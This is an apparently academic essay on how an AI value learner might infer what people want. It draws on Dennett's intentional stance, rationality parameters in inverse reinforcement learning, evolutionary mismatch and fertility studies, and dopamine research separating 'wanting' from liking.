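Language can narrow down a person's desires much further. Dennett imagines a diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could work that out by watching the diner. But speech can also make desires look more exact than they are. Someone who asks for baked beans has no particular number in mind, and would be puzzled if the waiter asked how many. People often have to say something more precise than they wanted, and may then feel bound to want exactly what they said. A value learner should therefore listen to people as well as watch them, without holding them to every detail of what they say.

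### Making room for mistakes

People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Dennett advises starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising downwards as necessary, but he leaves open how to revise. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad*, a critical study of his account, describes the interpreter as descending to the design stance when she cannot count on rationality. She then needs facts about how human minds work, such as how much they can remember and which errors they are prone to.

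The Boltzmann formula allows for error only through *β*. Suppose the woman takes her pill on four days and misses it on the fifth. With *β* at 1, the missed pill counts as strongly for fitness as each pill she took counts against it, and the odds in favour of her own plans fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 400 to 1. But people forget pills when they travel or oversleep, regardless of what they want. A learner that knew this about human memory, and that she had spent the fifth day on a train, could ignore the omission. The other four choices would then favour her own plans by about 3,000 to 1. Here the design stance helps identify which of her actions are poor evidence of what she wants, but it does not reveal what she wants.

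Repeated errors mislead a learner more than occasional ones. If a bias makes a person choose the worse of two options nine times out of ten, a learner with *β* at 1 will conclude that she values the worse option about 2.2 units more than the better one. Observing more of her choices will only make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion. To avoid the mistake, it needs a model of the particular error.

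Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, built such a model for drivers who plan sensibly but do not notice everything on the road. In their simplified road grid, a car that drives over ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways, perhaps into a parked car. A driver who tends to overlook ice will choose a route that would be fine without it. The researchers simulated 100 trips by such a driver and gave them to a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumes that drivers see everything. The method could explain the trips only as random error or a liking for ice. The driver it reconstructed was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to arrive. The original had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the reconstructed driver largely avoided one of them. In this case, none of the rewards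 they tried could reproduce the behavior of a driver who overlooks ice.

Their own method looks for habits of attention instead. They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers in the grid, and on 215 more in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. In the Waymo scenes, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover a driver's habits. In the grid, the method could detect a tendency to overlook ice or traffic cones more easily than a tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that the simulated drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their habits. These results are encouraging, but they come only from simulated drivers. The method was also given the drivers' aims and inferred their errors from them, whereas a value learner has to discover both together.

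In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) addressed biases in how people choose between answers when their choices are used to train chatbots. In a famous example of such a bias, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely it was that a bias of this sort lay behind each choice. They then lowered *β* for the choices likely to be biased, so that those choices counted for less in training.

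To test the method, they simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these ratings with *β* fixed at 1 gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted *β* it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The gain depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. The improvement over the fixed *β* was above 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judging model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but close to zero for the four types on which it was nearly guessing.

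These questions had correct answers, some of which the researchers used to tune the method, but nobody can give a value learner the correct answers about what a particular person wants. If she keeps choosing sweet food, the learner may attribute this to a bias toward immediate pleasure or to a liking for sweet food, and its lists of known biases will not always show which explanation is right. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a machine overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but reply that they do this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence in Linda's case, where the error is one of logic, but a weaker one when someone chooses a third slice of cake, because she may simply like cake.

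Dennett holds that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional stance may not yield a stable interpretation, and that in such cases there is no fact about exactly what they believe or want. If he is right, a value learner that always settled on a single aim would sometimes be making one up. It would do better to keep several possible aims open and, where it can, ask the person.

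## Why do the two readings give different answers?

An interpreter may be unsure what the woman on the pill wants from life and still be fairly sure that she isn't trying to spread her genes. A biologist can be about as sure that sexual desire exists because it spread her ancestors' genes. Both can be right, because the interpreter is explaining what she wants, while the biologist is explaining why sexual desire evolved.

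### Why the mechanism exists and why she acted

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. Part of the answer was that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air passed over that night. Another part was that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so ancestors that left in time had more descendants. Mayr called the day length and the cold air proximate causes. He called the history of selection an ultimate cause, meaning that it is further back, not that it is more important.

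Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions. What triggers and controls the behaviour? How does it develop during the animal's life? How does it contribute to survival and reproduction? How did it evolve from earlier forms? The first two questions are about proximate causes, and the last two are about ultimate causes.

When we take the design stance toward a human being with natural selection in the designer's place, we get an ultimate explanation, such as why people have sexual desire at all. The intentional stance gives a proximate one, such as why this woman took a pill this morning. (Many proximate explanations have nothing to do with beliefs or desires. Day length affects a warbler through its hormones, whatever the bird thinks about the season.)

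Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, explain why people easily mistake the ultimate explanation of a person's behavior for an account of what she wants. Selection keeps whatever reproduces well, which superficially resembles pursuing a goal. Because brains do contain systems that pursue goals, it is easy to confuse the two and conclude that organisms pursue the "goal" of evolution. Tooby and Cosmides add that people like explanations based on purpose so much that even physicists talk about what a muon wants.

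But the difference between the questions does not by itself explain why the answers differ. If selection had produced people who wanted only to leave as many descendants as possible, the biologist and the interpreter would both give fitness as the answer.

### Stand-ins for fitness

Selection produced more specific desires and feelings instead of a desire for fitness. People get hungry, fear heights, fall in love, and become attached to the babies they look after. Each of these tended to promote fitness among our ancestors.

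One reason is that information about fitness arrives too late for an animal to use. An animal that mates with its sibling may have sickly offspring, but it can't learn from this before it mates, and many insects die before their eggs hatch. Selection avoids this problem because it works over generations. Animals that happened to be averse to mating with the companions they grew up with left healthier descendants, so the aversion spread without any animal having to understand inbreeding.

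A computer simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991 shows how this can happen. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and carnivores. Each had one neural network that chose its actions and another that judged how well things were going. The creature's genes fixed the judging network for life, while the acting network learned to do whatever earned good judgments. The simulated world supplied no rewards of its own. A creature whose genes made it judge the approach of a carnivore as good would learn to run towards carnivores, and would leave few descendants. Over many generations the judgments improved, although no creature tracked how many offspring it had.

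An animal has one life in which to learn, so it has to start with some of its evaluations in place. That is enough to explain why selection would rely on stand-ins for fitness, even if a general drive to maximise fitness is not strictly impossible. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) makes the stronger claim that such a drive is impossible, and compares it to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win". But in 2017 the program AlphaZero learned to play superb chess from little more than the rules and the results of its games. It needed tens of millions of games to do this, and along the way it learned to evaluate positions that were still far from checkmate.

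### Natural selection as an employer

Economists can work out which stand-ins would be best. They study principals, who want a result, and agents, who act for them and know things the principals don't. For instance, an employer who can't watch her salesman has to decide what to reward him for. In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels put natural selection in the employer's position. The "reward" it sets is a utility function, a measure of how much the agent wants each option. Selection needn't want anything for this to work, because a utility function spreads when the agents who have it leave the most descendants.

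In the model, agents choose whatever they estimate has the highest utility, and selection can adjust utility to suit conditions that recur over many generations. Agents can also see local conditions that selection could not have anticipated. The important assumption is that agents only imperfectly understand how their actions affect their descendants.

A simplified version of the argument fits in three lines. Let the true effect of an action *a* on an agent's expected number of offspring be

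*F*(*a*) = *m*(*a*) + *x*(*a*)

Here *m* is the average effect of the action under ancestral conditions, and *x* is the adjustment for local circumstances. The agent sees *x* correctly but misjudges *m*, believing it to be *k*. If she cared only about offspring, she would choose the action with the highest *k* + *x*, which may not be the best one. Now suppose that selection gives her a taste *t* for the action itself, so that her utility is

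*U*(*a*) = *k*(*a*) + *x*(*a*) + *t*(*a*)

This equals the true effect *F* exactly when

*t*(*a*) = *m*(*a*) − *k*(*a*)

The best taste therefore equals the amount by which she underestimates the action's value. If she understood the consequences perfectly, *k* would equal *m*, the taste would be zero, and a plain desire for offspring would be best.

Suppose climbing a tree for sweet fruit added 0.10 to an ancestor's expected offspring, but she estimated the benefit at only 0.02. This tree has thorns, which subtract 0.05. By her estimate the climb is worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so she stays on the ground and misses a real gain of 0.05. If she also has a taste for sweetness worth 0.08, she climbs. If there is a leopard in the tree, which would subtract 0.50, she stays down despite the taste. A taste is better than a fixed instinct to climb because it lets her act on what she can see.

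Now she moves to a city where sugar is cheap, and eating more of it reduces her expected offspring by, say, 0.01. She has read about this and believes it, so *k* is now −0.01. The taste is still 0.08, so the utility of another slice of cake is 0.07, and she eats it. She does so because she wants it, not because she is mistaken about it, and better information about its effects on her fitness will not stop her wanting it.

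The model describes what selection would favour if it could adjust tastes freely, which it often cannot. The model is also consistent with people wanting descendants in addition to having these tastes. If our ancestors had no useful idea of how their actions affected their descendants, that desire would have helped them little and selection need not have produced it, but we cannot tell from the model alone whether humans have it.

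### The screwdriver and the cake

Tooby and Cosmides call organisms like this adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers, meaning that they run evolved mechanisms without pursuing fitness as a goal. If a woman salts her eggs, someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt increases her fitness. Someone who thinks of them as adaptation-executers will ask what mechanism makes salt taste good, and how that mechanism helped people whose diets contained little salt.

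The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term among people interested in AI with a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is a Phillips screwdriver, which has a cross-shaped tip. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but it will not reshape itself to fit a screw with a single straight slot. The screwdriver is a piece of metal with a certain shape, and its purpose was only in the designer's mind. A murderer could use it as a weapon, and a child could later use it as a chisel.

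Yudkowsky applies the same distinctions to taste buds. They exist because liking sugar helped our ancestors reproduce, but in a person today they are sensors connected to circuits that make her want more of whatever triggers them. In a rich country, these circuits may lead her to eat too much chocolate, put on weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children. This is the opposite of the effect that produced the taste, but sugar has not been cheap for long enough for selection to change the taste much.

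He goes too far when he says that nobody who was deliberately maximising fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. One cookie makes almost no difference to anybody's fitness, and refusing one from a possible partner might do more harm than eating it. The comparison with a screwdriver can also mislead, because people are much more flexible. They learn new ways to get what they want, and they invented both chocolate and the pill. Because their methods change much faster than their basic tastes, the gap between their aims and fitness is wider than in a simpler animal. For example, humans can build sugar refineries to satisfy a liking for sweetness, while a monkey has to eat fruit.

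Biologists call this situation evolutionary mismatch. A mechanism operates in conditions unlike those in which selection shaped it, and no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it. In Tooby and Cosmides's view, present conditions do not explain why a mechanism exists. When behaviour still promotes fitness, this is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism behind it.

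Tobacco and cannabis were recent arrivals among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Symons cites fieldwork by Robert Bailey, who reported in 1985 that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men found it harder to marry. The drugs act on brain systems that evolved for other purposes. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden benefit in smoking, though a biologist who assumed that people maximise fitness would have to look for one.

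Mismatch is usually partial. As Symons points out, an environment counts as new for a species if even one relevant feature falls outside its historical range. Gravity has not changed, and the mechanisms for seeing in depth presumably work as well in an office as they did on the savannah. A mother's attachment to her baby still keeps the baby alive. It does the same for an adopted child, because closeness and care produce the feeling whether or not mother and child share genes.

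### Do modern people maximise their fitness?

People in rich countries have few children, but this alone doesn't show that they fail to maximise fitness. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that the highest birth rate is not necessarily the most successful. A couple with two children who each have three will have six grandchildren. A couple with four children would have only four grandchildren if they spread their money so thinly that each child could afford to raise only one. Having a small family might therefore be a good way to spread genes, just as laying four eggs can be better than laying five.

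Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this idea in 1995, using data from 7,107 men interviewed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. If small families were the best strategy, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but they had enough children of their own that their fathers still ended up with more grandchildren.

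Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, considered that sample potentially biased and ran a longer test in Sweden. They started with babies born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and followed 13,672 of them, along with all their registered descendants up to 2009. By then some had great-great-grandchildren. The researchers measured each person's fitness as

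*W* = Σ *r*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ, summed over all living descendants *i*

Here *r* is the descendant's relatedness to the original person and *v* is the descendant's reproductive value, which the researchers estimated from age, sex and existing family. A grandchild expected to have 1.2 more children would add 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.3.

The members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average. Their fitness rose with family size in close to a straight line, even up to the largest families, among people from richer and poorer families alike. The correlation between a person's number of children and their fitness was 0.84. If 1.7 were near the best number for fitness, fitness would have risen and then fallen as family size increased.

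Some of that correlation is automatic, since all of a person's descendants come through their children. The shape of the line is more informative, because it shows no sign that large families were at a disadvantage in later generations. The study is also observational, so we can't conclude that a typical couple would have gained as much by having eight children. Couples who did have eight may have been healthier or keener on family life, and may have passed this on. *W* also leaves out any help given to nephews and nieces, so it is not quite inclusive fitness, though it seems unlikely that people with small families made up the difference that way.

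Small families did bring social success. Children from families with seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families with one or two, and they were less likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest where the parents were already well off, and traces of it remained among the great-grandchildren. Goodman and colleagues conclude that in modern societies the behaviour that makes descendants prosperous conflicts with the behaviour that increases their number.

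Fertility has fallen further since that cohort had its children. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having about 2.25 children each, and that more than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady without migration. The fertility rate that year was about 1.4 in Sweden and 0.75 in South Korea. Both populations are among the richest and safest in history, and most of their members could raise more children than they do.

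In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) explain low fertility by evolved responses to conditions that have since changed. Among hunter-gatherers all wealth was food, and a well-fed woman conceived more easily, so her body turned income into children without anyone having to plan it. Women's bodies don't respond to money in this way. Parents also seem to have evolved to invest more in each child when skills bring a greater return. In an economy that pays for education, there is hardly any limit to how much they can usefully spend, so they have fewer children and start later, some so late that they end up with fewer than they wanted. Kaplan and colleagues found a good deal of support for this in American data, but they don't consider their tests definitive, partly because they ran some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

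### Does wealth still lead to children?

The evidence on wealth is more mixed. In most traditional societies, richer men have more children. But according to Liu and Lummaa (2013), Daniel Vining pointed out in 1986 that high-status families in modern societies do not use their resources to have more children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, fits this pattern, since women of higher social position had fewer children.

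But averages over a whole country can hide the opposite pattern within its regions. Suppose that in the countryside poor women have five children and rich women six, while in the city poor women have two and rich women three. The rich have more children in both places, but if 90% of the poor live in the countryside and 90% of the rich in the city, the national averages are 4.7 for the poor and 3.3 for the rich. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* (Alvergne and Lummaa, 2014) reports a similar pattern among women past childbearing age, whose reproductive success was lowest in the cities but rose with wealth in every region.

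Men and women can differ too. *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, a study of national surveys in Japan, found that for men born between 1971 and 1975, the higher their income, the more likely they were to have children, and to have at least three. Among women of the same age, those in regular employment were the least likely to have any children.

Findings like the Japanese one suggest that pursuing money and status still leads some people to have more children. This is weak evidence that anyone maximises fitness. A rich man who has three children when the average is two could still afford many more. The findings also don't show that he wanted the money for the sake of the children, since women may simply prefer to marry men who earn more. There may also be more to discover, because researchers long assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology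 of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this assumption is one reason they studied such populations less.

### How far have human aims left fitness behind?

Some biologists think the break with fitness is easy to exaggerate. Alexander (1990) observes that the goals people pursue may be several steps away from reproduction. Someone may want a good reputation, which tends to bring power, which tends to bring wealth, which helps in raising a family. Such a person may sincerely deny any interest in having descendants and still behave much as a fitness-maximiser would. Alexander argued in 1979 that culture follows the interests of the genes imperfectly, but more closely than we might have imagined.

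The anthropologist Paul Turke defended this kind of research, in which biologists measure whether a custom leads to more offspring and treat a positive result as a clue to how the mind works. For example, a study of Tibetans concluded that marriages in which several men share a wife promote fitness under certain conditions. Turke thought consciousness had evolved to help people cope with new social situations by letting them imagine what might happen and choose accordingly. If so, people could behave adaptively even in circumstances their ancestors never met.

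Symons replied that counting offspring reveals very little about minds. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably have more children than people who do not. Nobody would compare the two groups' birth rates to learn how humans see and avoid trucks, or infer that those who step aside are thinking about their genes. In the Tibetan case, the marriages were advantageous partly because of landlords, inheritance rules and taxes, which are too recent for selection to have prepared people for them.

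Symons also denied that people's behaviour is especially adaptive. In industrial societies most people choose to have many fewer children than they could. They know that they could have more, because they can see couples much like themselves with large families, yet few of them choose to follow that example. This is a better argument than the one about trucks, because it closes off the easiest defence. A defender of fitness-maximising can say that people try to maximise fitness but misjudge a strange new environment. That might explain why someone eats too much sugar. It is much less convincing about a couple who understand perfectly well that contraception prevents births and use it for that reason. (One can still suggest that the couple have an unconscious plan to increase their fitness, but that requires a part of them to have aims that they lack.)

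Writers on AI safety have taken up the dispute because natural selection is the best-known example of a process that produced intelligent minds without giving them the "goal" it was selecting for. Some of them use thought experiments to show how little people care about fitness as such. In one, a surgeon offers to replace a woman's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a routine that guides her to safe, fertile places more reliably. The surgeon will also keep her as attractive to partners as before. Almost everyone would refuse, although a fitness-maximiser would accept at once. In another, the woman's children could move into artificial bodies without genes. She might worry about whether they would be happy, but she would hardly stop loving them.

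The argument is about what people would choose, not what selection could have produced. It is therefore unaffected by the fair objection that the surgeon's offer is unrealistic because selection would already have made any small change to the mind that greatly increased fitness. The example of the children is the more telling of the two, because parental love is the human feeling closest to a concern for fitness. Parents love particular people, not genes, although genes explain why they feel this love.

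Evolutionary psychologists who emphasise how well brains serve genes mostly accept all this. They agree that animals are adaptation-executers but stress that the adaptations work very well. Every living animal descends from ancestors whose fears and appetites worked well enough for them to reproduce, while many others with worse ones left no descendants. Humans still avoid cliffs, feed their children and quarrel over partners. Symons himself repeats Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since farming was invented, because there are now so many more of them.

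That remark concerns the last ten thousand years, though, and fertility has fallen mostly in the last two hundred. The sides also disagree less than they appear to, because they are answering different questions. One is how closely behaviour tracks fitness, which can be measured and varies with the behaviour and the century. The other is whether people want fitness. Close tracking would not show that they do, because behaviour can produce a result without aiming at it, as when bees pollinate an orchard.

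A value learner would usually do much the same for a family under either reading, helping them to eat, stay healthy and keep the children out of the road. But suppose a couple in Uppsala have two children and are wondering whether to have more. Based on the Swedish data, a machine that took inclusive fitness as their purpose would urge them to have several, even though the children would probably do worse at school. If the couple replied that they wanted to give their two children a good start in life, the machine would treat this wish as a side effect of an instinct that no longer works properly.

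## Do parts of a person have aims that the person lacks?

A couple who use contraception for years may not want more descendants themselves, but perhaps some part of them does. If parts of a person can have their own aims, a value learner might do better to examine people's brains than to watch what they do or ask what they want. The obvious place to start is the reward circuits, the brain systems that make people pursue food, sex and company. If these circuits assign a value to everything a person might pursue, a machine that measured them might read her values directly. Whether this would work depends on what the circuits register, and on whether the values belong to the person or only to a part of her.

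### "Wanting" without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal others, produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge did too, and recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he had assumed wanting a thing and liking it necessarily went together.

Experiments on rats changed his mind. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste even if it never goes looking for food. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, after a toxin injection. These rats never ate, drank or went after any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into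 their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of liking it. After training gave them an aversion to the taste, they gaped at it instead, so the licking was not just a fixed reflex to sugar.

Rats with almost no dopamine also have trouble moving, so this experiment alone does not show that they had stopped wanting food. Other evidence makes that interpretation more likely. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats became keener to pursue and eat food but showed no sign of liking it more. In humans, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it.

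Robinson and Berridge call the effect of dopamine "wanting", in quotation marks. An ordinary desire has a goal the person could state, such as catching the next train. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting" has less to do with such goals than with cues that signal a reward, which become conspicuous and attractive.

According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated use of a drug makes some people's dopamine systems increasingly reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it, and the change can last for years. A woman who sincerely wants to quit cocaine, and no longer expects to enjoy it much, can then feel an intense urge to use it when she sees a pipe. Most people who try drugs are not in this position. Only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and many people take drugs for ordinary reasons, such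 as pleasure or fitting in.

### Can a brain system want anything?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it makes no sense to say that the woman's dopamine system "wants" cocaine while she wants to quit. In a 2003 book they argued that words like "want" apply only to a whole living animal, and that applying them to a brain is the mereological fallacy, a mistake about parts and wholes. It would be the same mistake to say that a runner's legs won a race. Their argument also makes it senseless to say that a brain lacks desires. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, explain that they are clarifying the concepts neuroscientists use, not proposing a rival theory of the brain. An experiment on dopamine therefore could not prove them wrong.

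Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of the brain turn out, surprisingly, to do things very like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness justifies extending those words to them. As Drayson notes, even Wittgenstein, whose work inspired the objection, allowed psychological words to be applied to things that behave like a human being. Extending the words also lets psychologists divide an intelligent capacity, such as seeing depth, among simpler and simpler subsystems. In Dennett's later view, people are made of such agent-like parts, and the view allows a part to have an aim that the person lacks.

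Dennett seems right that saying a part of a person wants something does no harm in science, so long as nobody draws the conclusions they would draw about a whole person. If a woman wants cocaine, we expect her to weigh it against keeping her job, and to lose interest in a packet once she learns that it contains flour. The "wanting" that Robinson and Berridge describe can be much cruder. They mention drug users who hunt for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. Even if we say that the dopamine system wants cocaine, we cannot assume that it wants cocaine the way a person would.

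Hornsby thinks that Dennett should have kept to his view of 1969, when he reserved talk of beliefs and desires for whole people. Her argument starts from Descartes, who held that an immaterial soul moves the body by acting on a gland in the middle of the brain. When a woman raises her hand, her soul cannot want the gland to move, because people can raise their hands without knowing anything about glands. But if her soul wants the hand to move, it seems to have a magical power over something at a distance. Hornsby argues that philosophers who replace the soul with a piece of brain face the same dilemma, and that only a whole person can raise a hand because she wants to. Hornsby accepts that we may treat parts of a person as if they had desires, much as we might say that a word processor believes we want a capital letter after every full stop, but she denies that these are real desires.

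This is a good argument against the idea of a little person in the head who knows what hands are for. It is weaker against Dennett, because he holds that a person's simplest parts know nothing, and he can say that a brain event causes the movement without understanding how. The disagreement still matters for the addict. For Dennett, the aims of her dopamine system differ from hers only in degree, whereas for Hornsby the system has no aims. On Hornsby's view, we can learn from studying the system what enables her to want things, but this cannot take the place of her reasons.

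Even in 1969 Dennett did not completely separate the personal and subpersonal levels. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* points to a passage where he says that a reason is someone's real reason for acting if an event in their brain with the same content was among the causes of the action. If he is right, a good enough brain scan could in principle show whether a man gave to charity out of kindness or to impress a colleague. But the scan would reveal the man's own reason, not the aim of one of his parts.

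On Drayson's account, personal and subpersonal explanations can both be true because they answer different questions. A horizontal explanation cites earlier events to explain why something happened. For example, a window broke because someone threw a stone. A vertical explanation describes a thing's parts to explain its features. For example, glass shatters as it does because of its molecular structure. Drayson takes personal explanations to be horizontal and subpersonal ones to be vertical. "She smoked because she wanted to calm down" would be horizontal, while the workings of her dopamine system would explain vertically why she is prone to cravings.

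Dänzer objects that subpersonal explanations are often horizontal too. An example could be a relapse in which the sight of a pipe triggers dopamine release, the pipe captures the woman's attention, and she reaches for it. This sequence explains why she smoked on that occasion, so it may well compete with the reason she gives.

Dänzer proposes classifying statements by their obvious subject matter instead. A statement is personal if anyone who fully understands it can see that it is about a person's mental states or intentional actions, and subpersonal if they can see that it is about her parts or internal organisation. For example, "She wants cocaine" is personal, while "Her dopamine system reacts strongly to pipes" is subpersonal. The definition does not specify how the two kinds of statement are related, so a value learner that has measured the reaction to pipes still needs an argument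 to infer what she wants from it.

Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, doubts that there is a separate personal level. In his view, the best models of human behaviour combine whatever elements work. They may include beliefs and desires alongside processes that nobody could notice in themselves, without putting the two on different levels. He mainly objects to philosophers who set aside an awkward finding because it is "merely" subpersonal. A molecular biologist could not ignore a relevant fact about biochemistry just because it came from another field.

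He is right that a learner should not ignore the dopamine evidence on such grounds. But his mixed models only have to explain behaviour, while a value learner also has to work out what the machine should serve. The best model of a relapse might include the woman's resolution to quit, her sensitised dopamine system and the pipe on the table. It could predict perfectly what she will do without showing which of these the machine should serve.

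### Functions mistaken for motives

The brain systems behind sex and parental care exist because they helped to spread our ancestors' genes. In *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher David Buller argued against inferring from this that the systems aim to produce descendants, and that people unconsciously do too. Hagen's *Response to Buller* reproduced the essay and answered it point by point on behalf of evolutionary psychologists.

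Buller distinguishes two things that people call unconscious. Pat may be jealous of Kim's flirtation with Leslie without realising it. Pat's brain may also be using the images on Pat's retinas to estimate how far away Kim is, without Pat being aware of it. The claim about jealousy concerns what Pat feels, and accepting it would change Pat's view of Pat's own motives, whereas accepting the claim about distance would not. Drayson similarly observes that psychoanalysts usually explain behaviour by the beliefs and desires of the whole person, even when these are unconscious. An unconscious wish for descendants would therefore have to be the woman's own, and we would need the same kind of evidence for it as for Pat's jealousy.

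Evolutionary history is not evidence of that kind. Buller traces the mistake of treating it as such to the phrase "in order to". If he goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, a thought of getting ice cream is among the causes of his going. If a male lion kills cubs in order to make their mother fertile again, the phrase means that killing cubs had this effect in the past and that males that did it left more offspring, whether or not any lion ever had fertility in mind. People confuse the two meanings when they chain them together, saying that a woman sleeps with a lover in order to enjoy herself, in order to get good genes for her children. The first "in order to" gives her motive, while the second gives a possible selected function of the desire.

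Buller also has an empirical argument against an unconscious desire for children. Two biologists, Robin Baker and Mark Bellis, suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom may be following an unconscious programme to reproduce. Buller replies that people are good at getting what they want, so if they unconsciously wanted children, men should slip out of condoms more often and women should forget more of their pills. The simpler explanation is that people want sex, love and the welfare of the children they have.

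One could reply that the unconscious programme is too specialised to cope with contraception. Buller thinks that selection would then have let general intelligence take over when the programme failed. Hagen rejects this because he thinks evolution can produce only specialised adaptations. But even if Hagen is right, the reply does not justify attributing an unconscious desire for children. A mechanism that goes on producing sexual desire for years, and never responds to the absence of children, does not behave as though it aimed at children and is more like the taste for sugar.

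Hagen accepts Buller's main point, that it is an error to infer motives from functions. He agrees that some prominent evolutionists have made this error but denies that it is typical of the field. His account of physical attraction keeps motive and function apart. When a woman finds a man attractive, her brain has assessed how symmetrical his body is without her noticing. People may have evolved to prefer symmetry because it went with good genes, but neither the woman nor her brain has to be looking for good genes.

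Hagen still thinks that people can be wrong about their motives. He imagines three men who are angry with their partners. One says that women should not be out at night, another says that his partner had promised to cook dinner, and the third admits that he is jealous of his partner's friendship with another man. The first two may well be jealous without knowing it, although Hagen considers it nonsense to say that they unconsciously want to increase their fitness. This seems right, and a learner could test for jealousy. If the first man doesn't mind his partner being out late with her sister, that principle is probably not the real reason for his anger. Evolutionary theory may suggest looking for jealousy, but the evidence that he is jealous has to come from observing him.

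### What a learner could take from the circuit

Drug users can also be wrong about what they are doing. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to have any detectable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless. They often insisted they had tried each equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

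If one participant pressed the button for the tiny dose four times out of five, a learner using the Boltzmann formula with *β* = 1 would infer from his choices that he valued the dose about 1.4 units (the natural logarithm of 4) more than salt water. If it went by what he said, it would infer that he valued them equally. If Robinson and Berridge are right, the activity of his dopamine system would fit his choices rather than what he said. The record shows that he was wrong about how often he had pressed each button, but he may still have been right to call the cocaine worthless, because he may have had an urge to press a button whose effects he did not value at all.

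The stakes are higher for the woman who keeps smoking cocaine and says she wants to stop. A learner that inferred her values from her choices would conclude that she values the drug, and would grow more certain with each relapse. If it relied on her words instead, it would conclude that she doesn't. If it relied on her dopamine system, its conclusion would depend on when it took the measurement, because cues trigger "wanting" in bursts. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over. A learner that inferred their values from cravings would conclude that they care little about cigarettes for most of the flight and a great deal near the end.

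Facts about the brain can still help the learner interpret the woman's choices. If she smokes to escape the misery of withdrawal, smoking is a means to something she wants, and a medicine that relieved the misery should help her stop. If the cause is sensitised "wanting", relief from withdrawal will not be enough, and keeping her away from pipes and the people she smoked with may help more. Robinson and Berridge favour the second explanation for compulsive addiction, partly because people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, but they accept that many addicts also take drugs to avoid distress. A learner that could distinguish these causes could identify which choices are poor evidence of her aims, as the models of biased agents did for drivers who overlook ice. It would also have evidence of a conflict that her choices alone might not reveal.

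The learner should not expect wanting and liking to conflict everywhere. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally matches the value of the reward, and that most cases where wanting and liking diverge involve drugs, disease or an experimenter's interference. For everyday choices, a scan of the reward circuits might therefore add little to what the learner could find out by watching the person's behavior.

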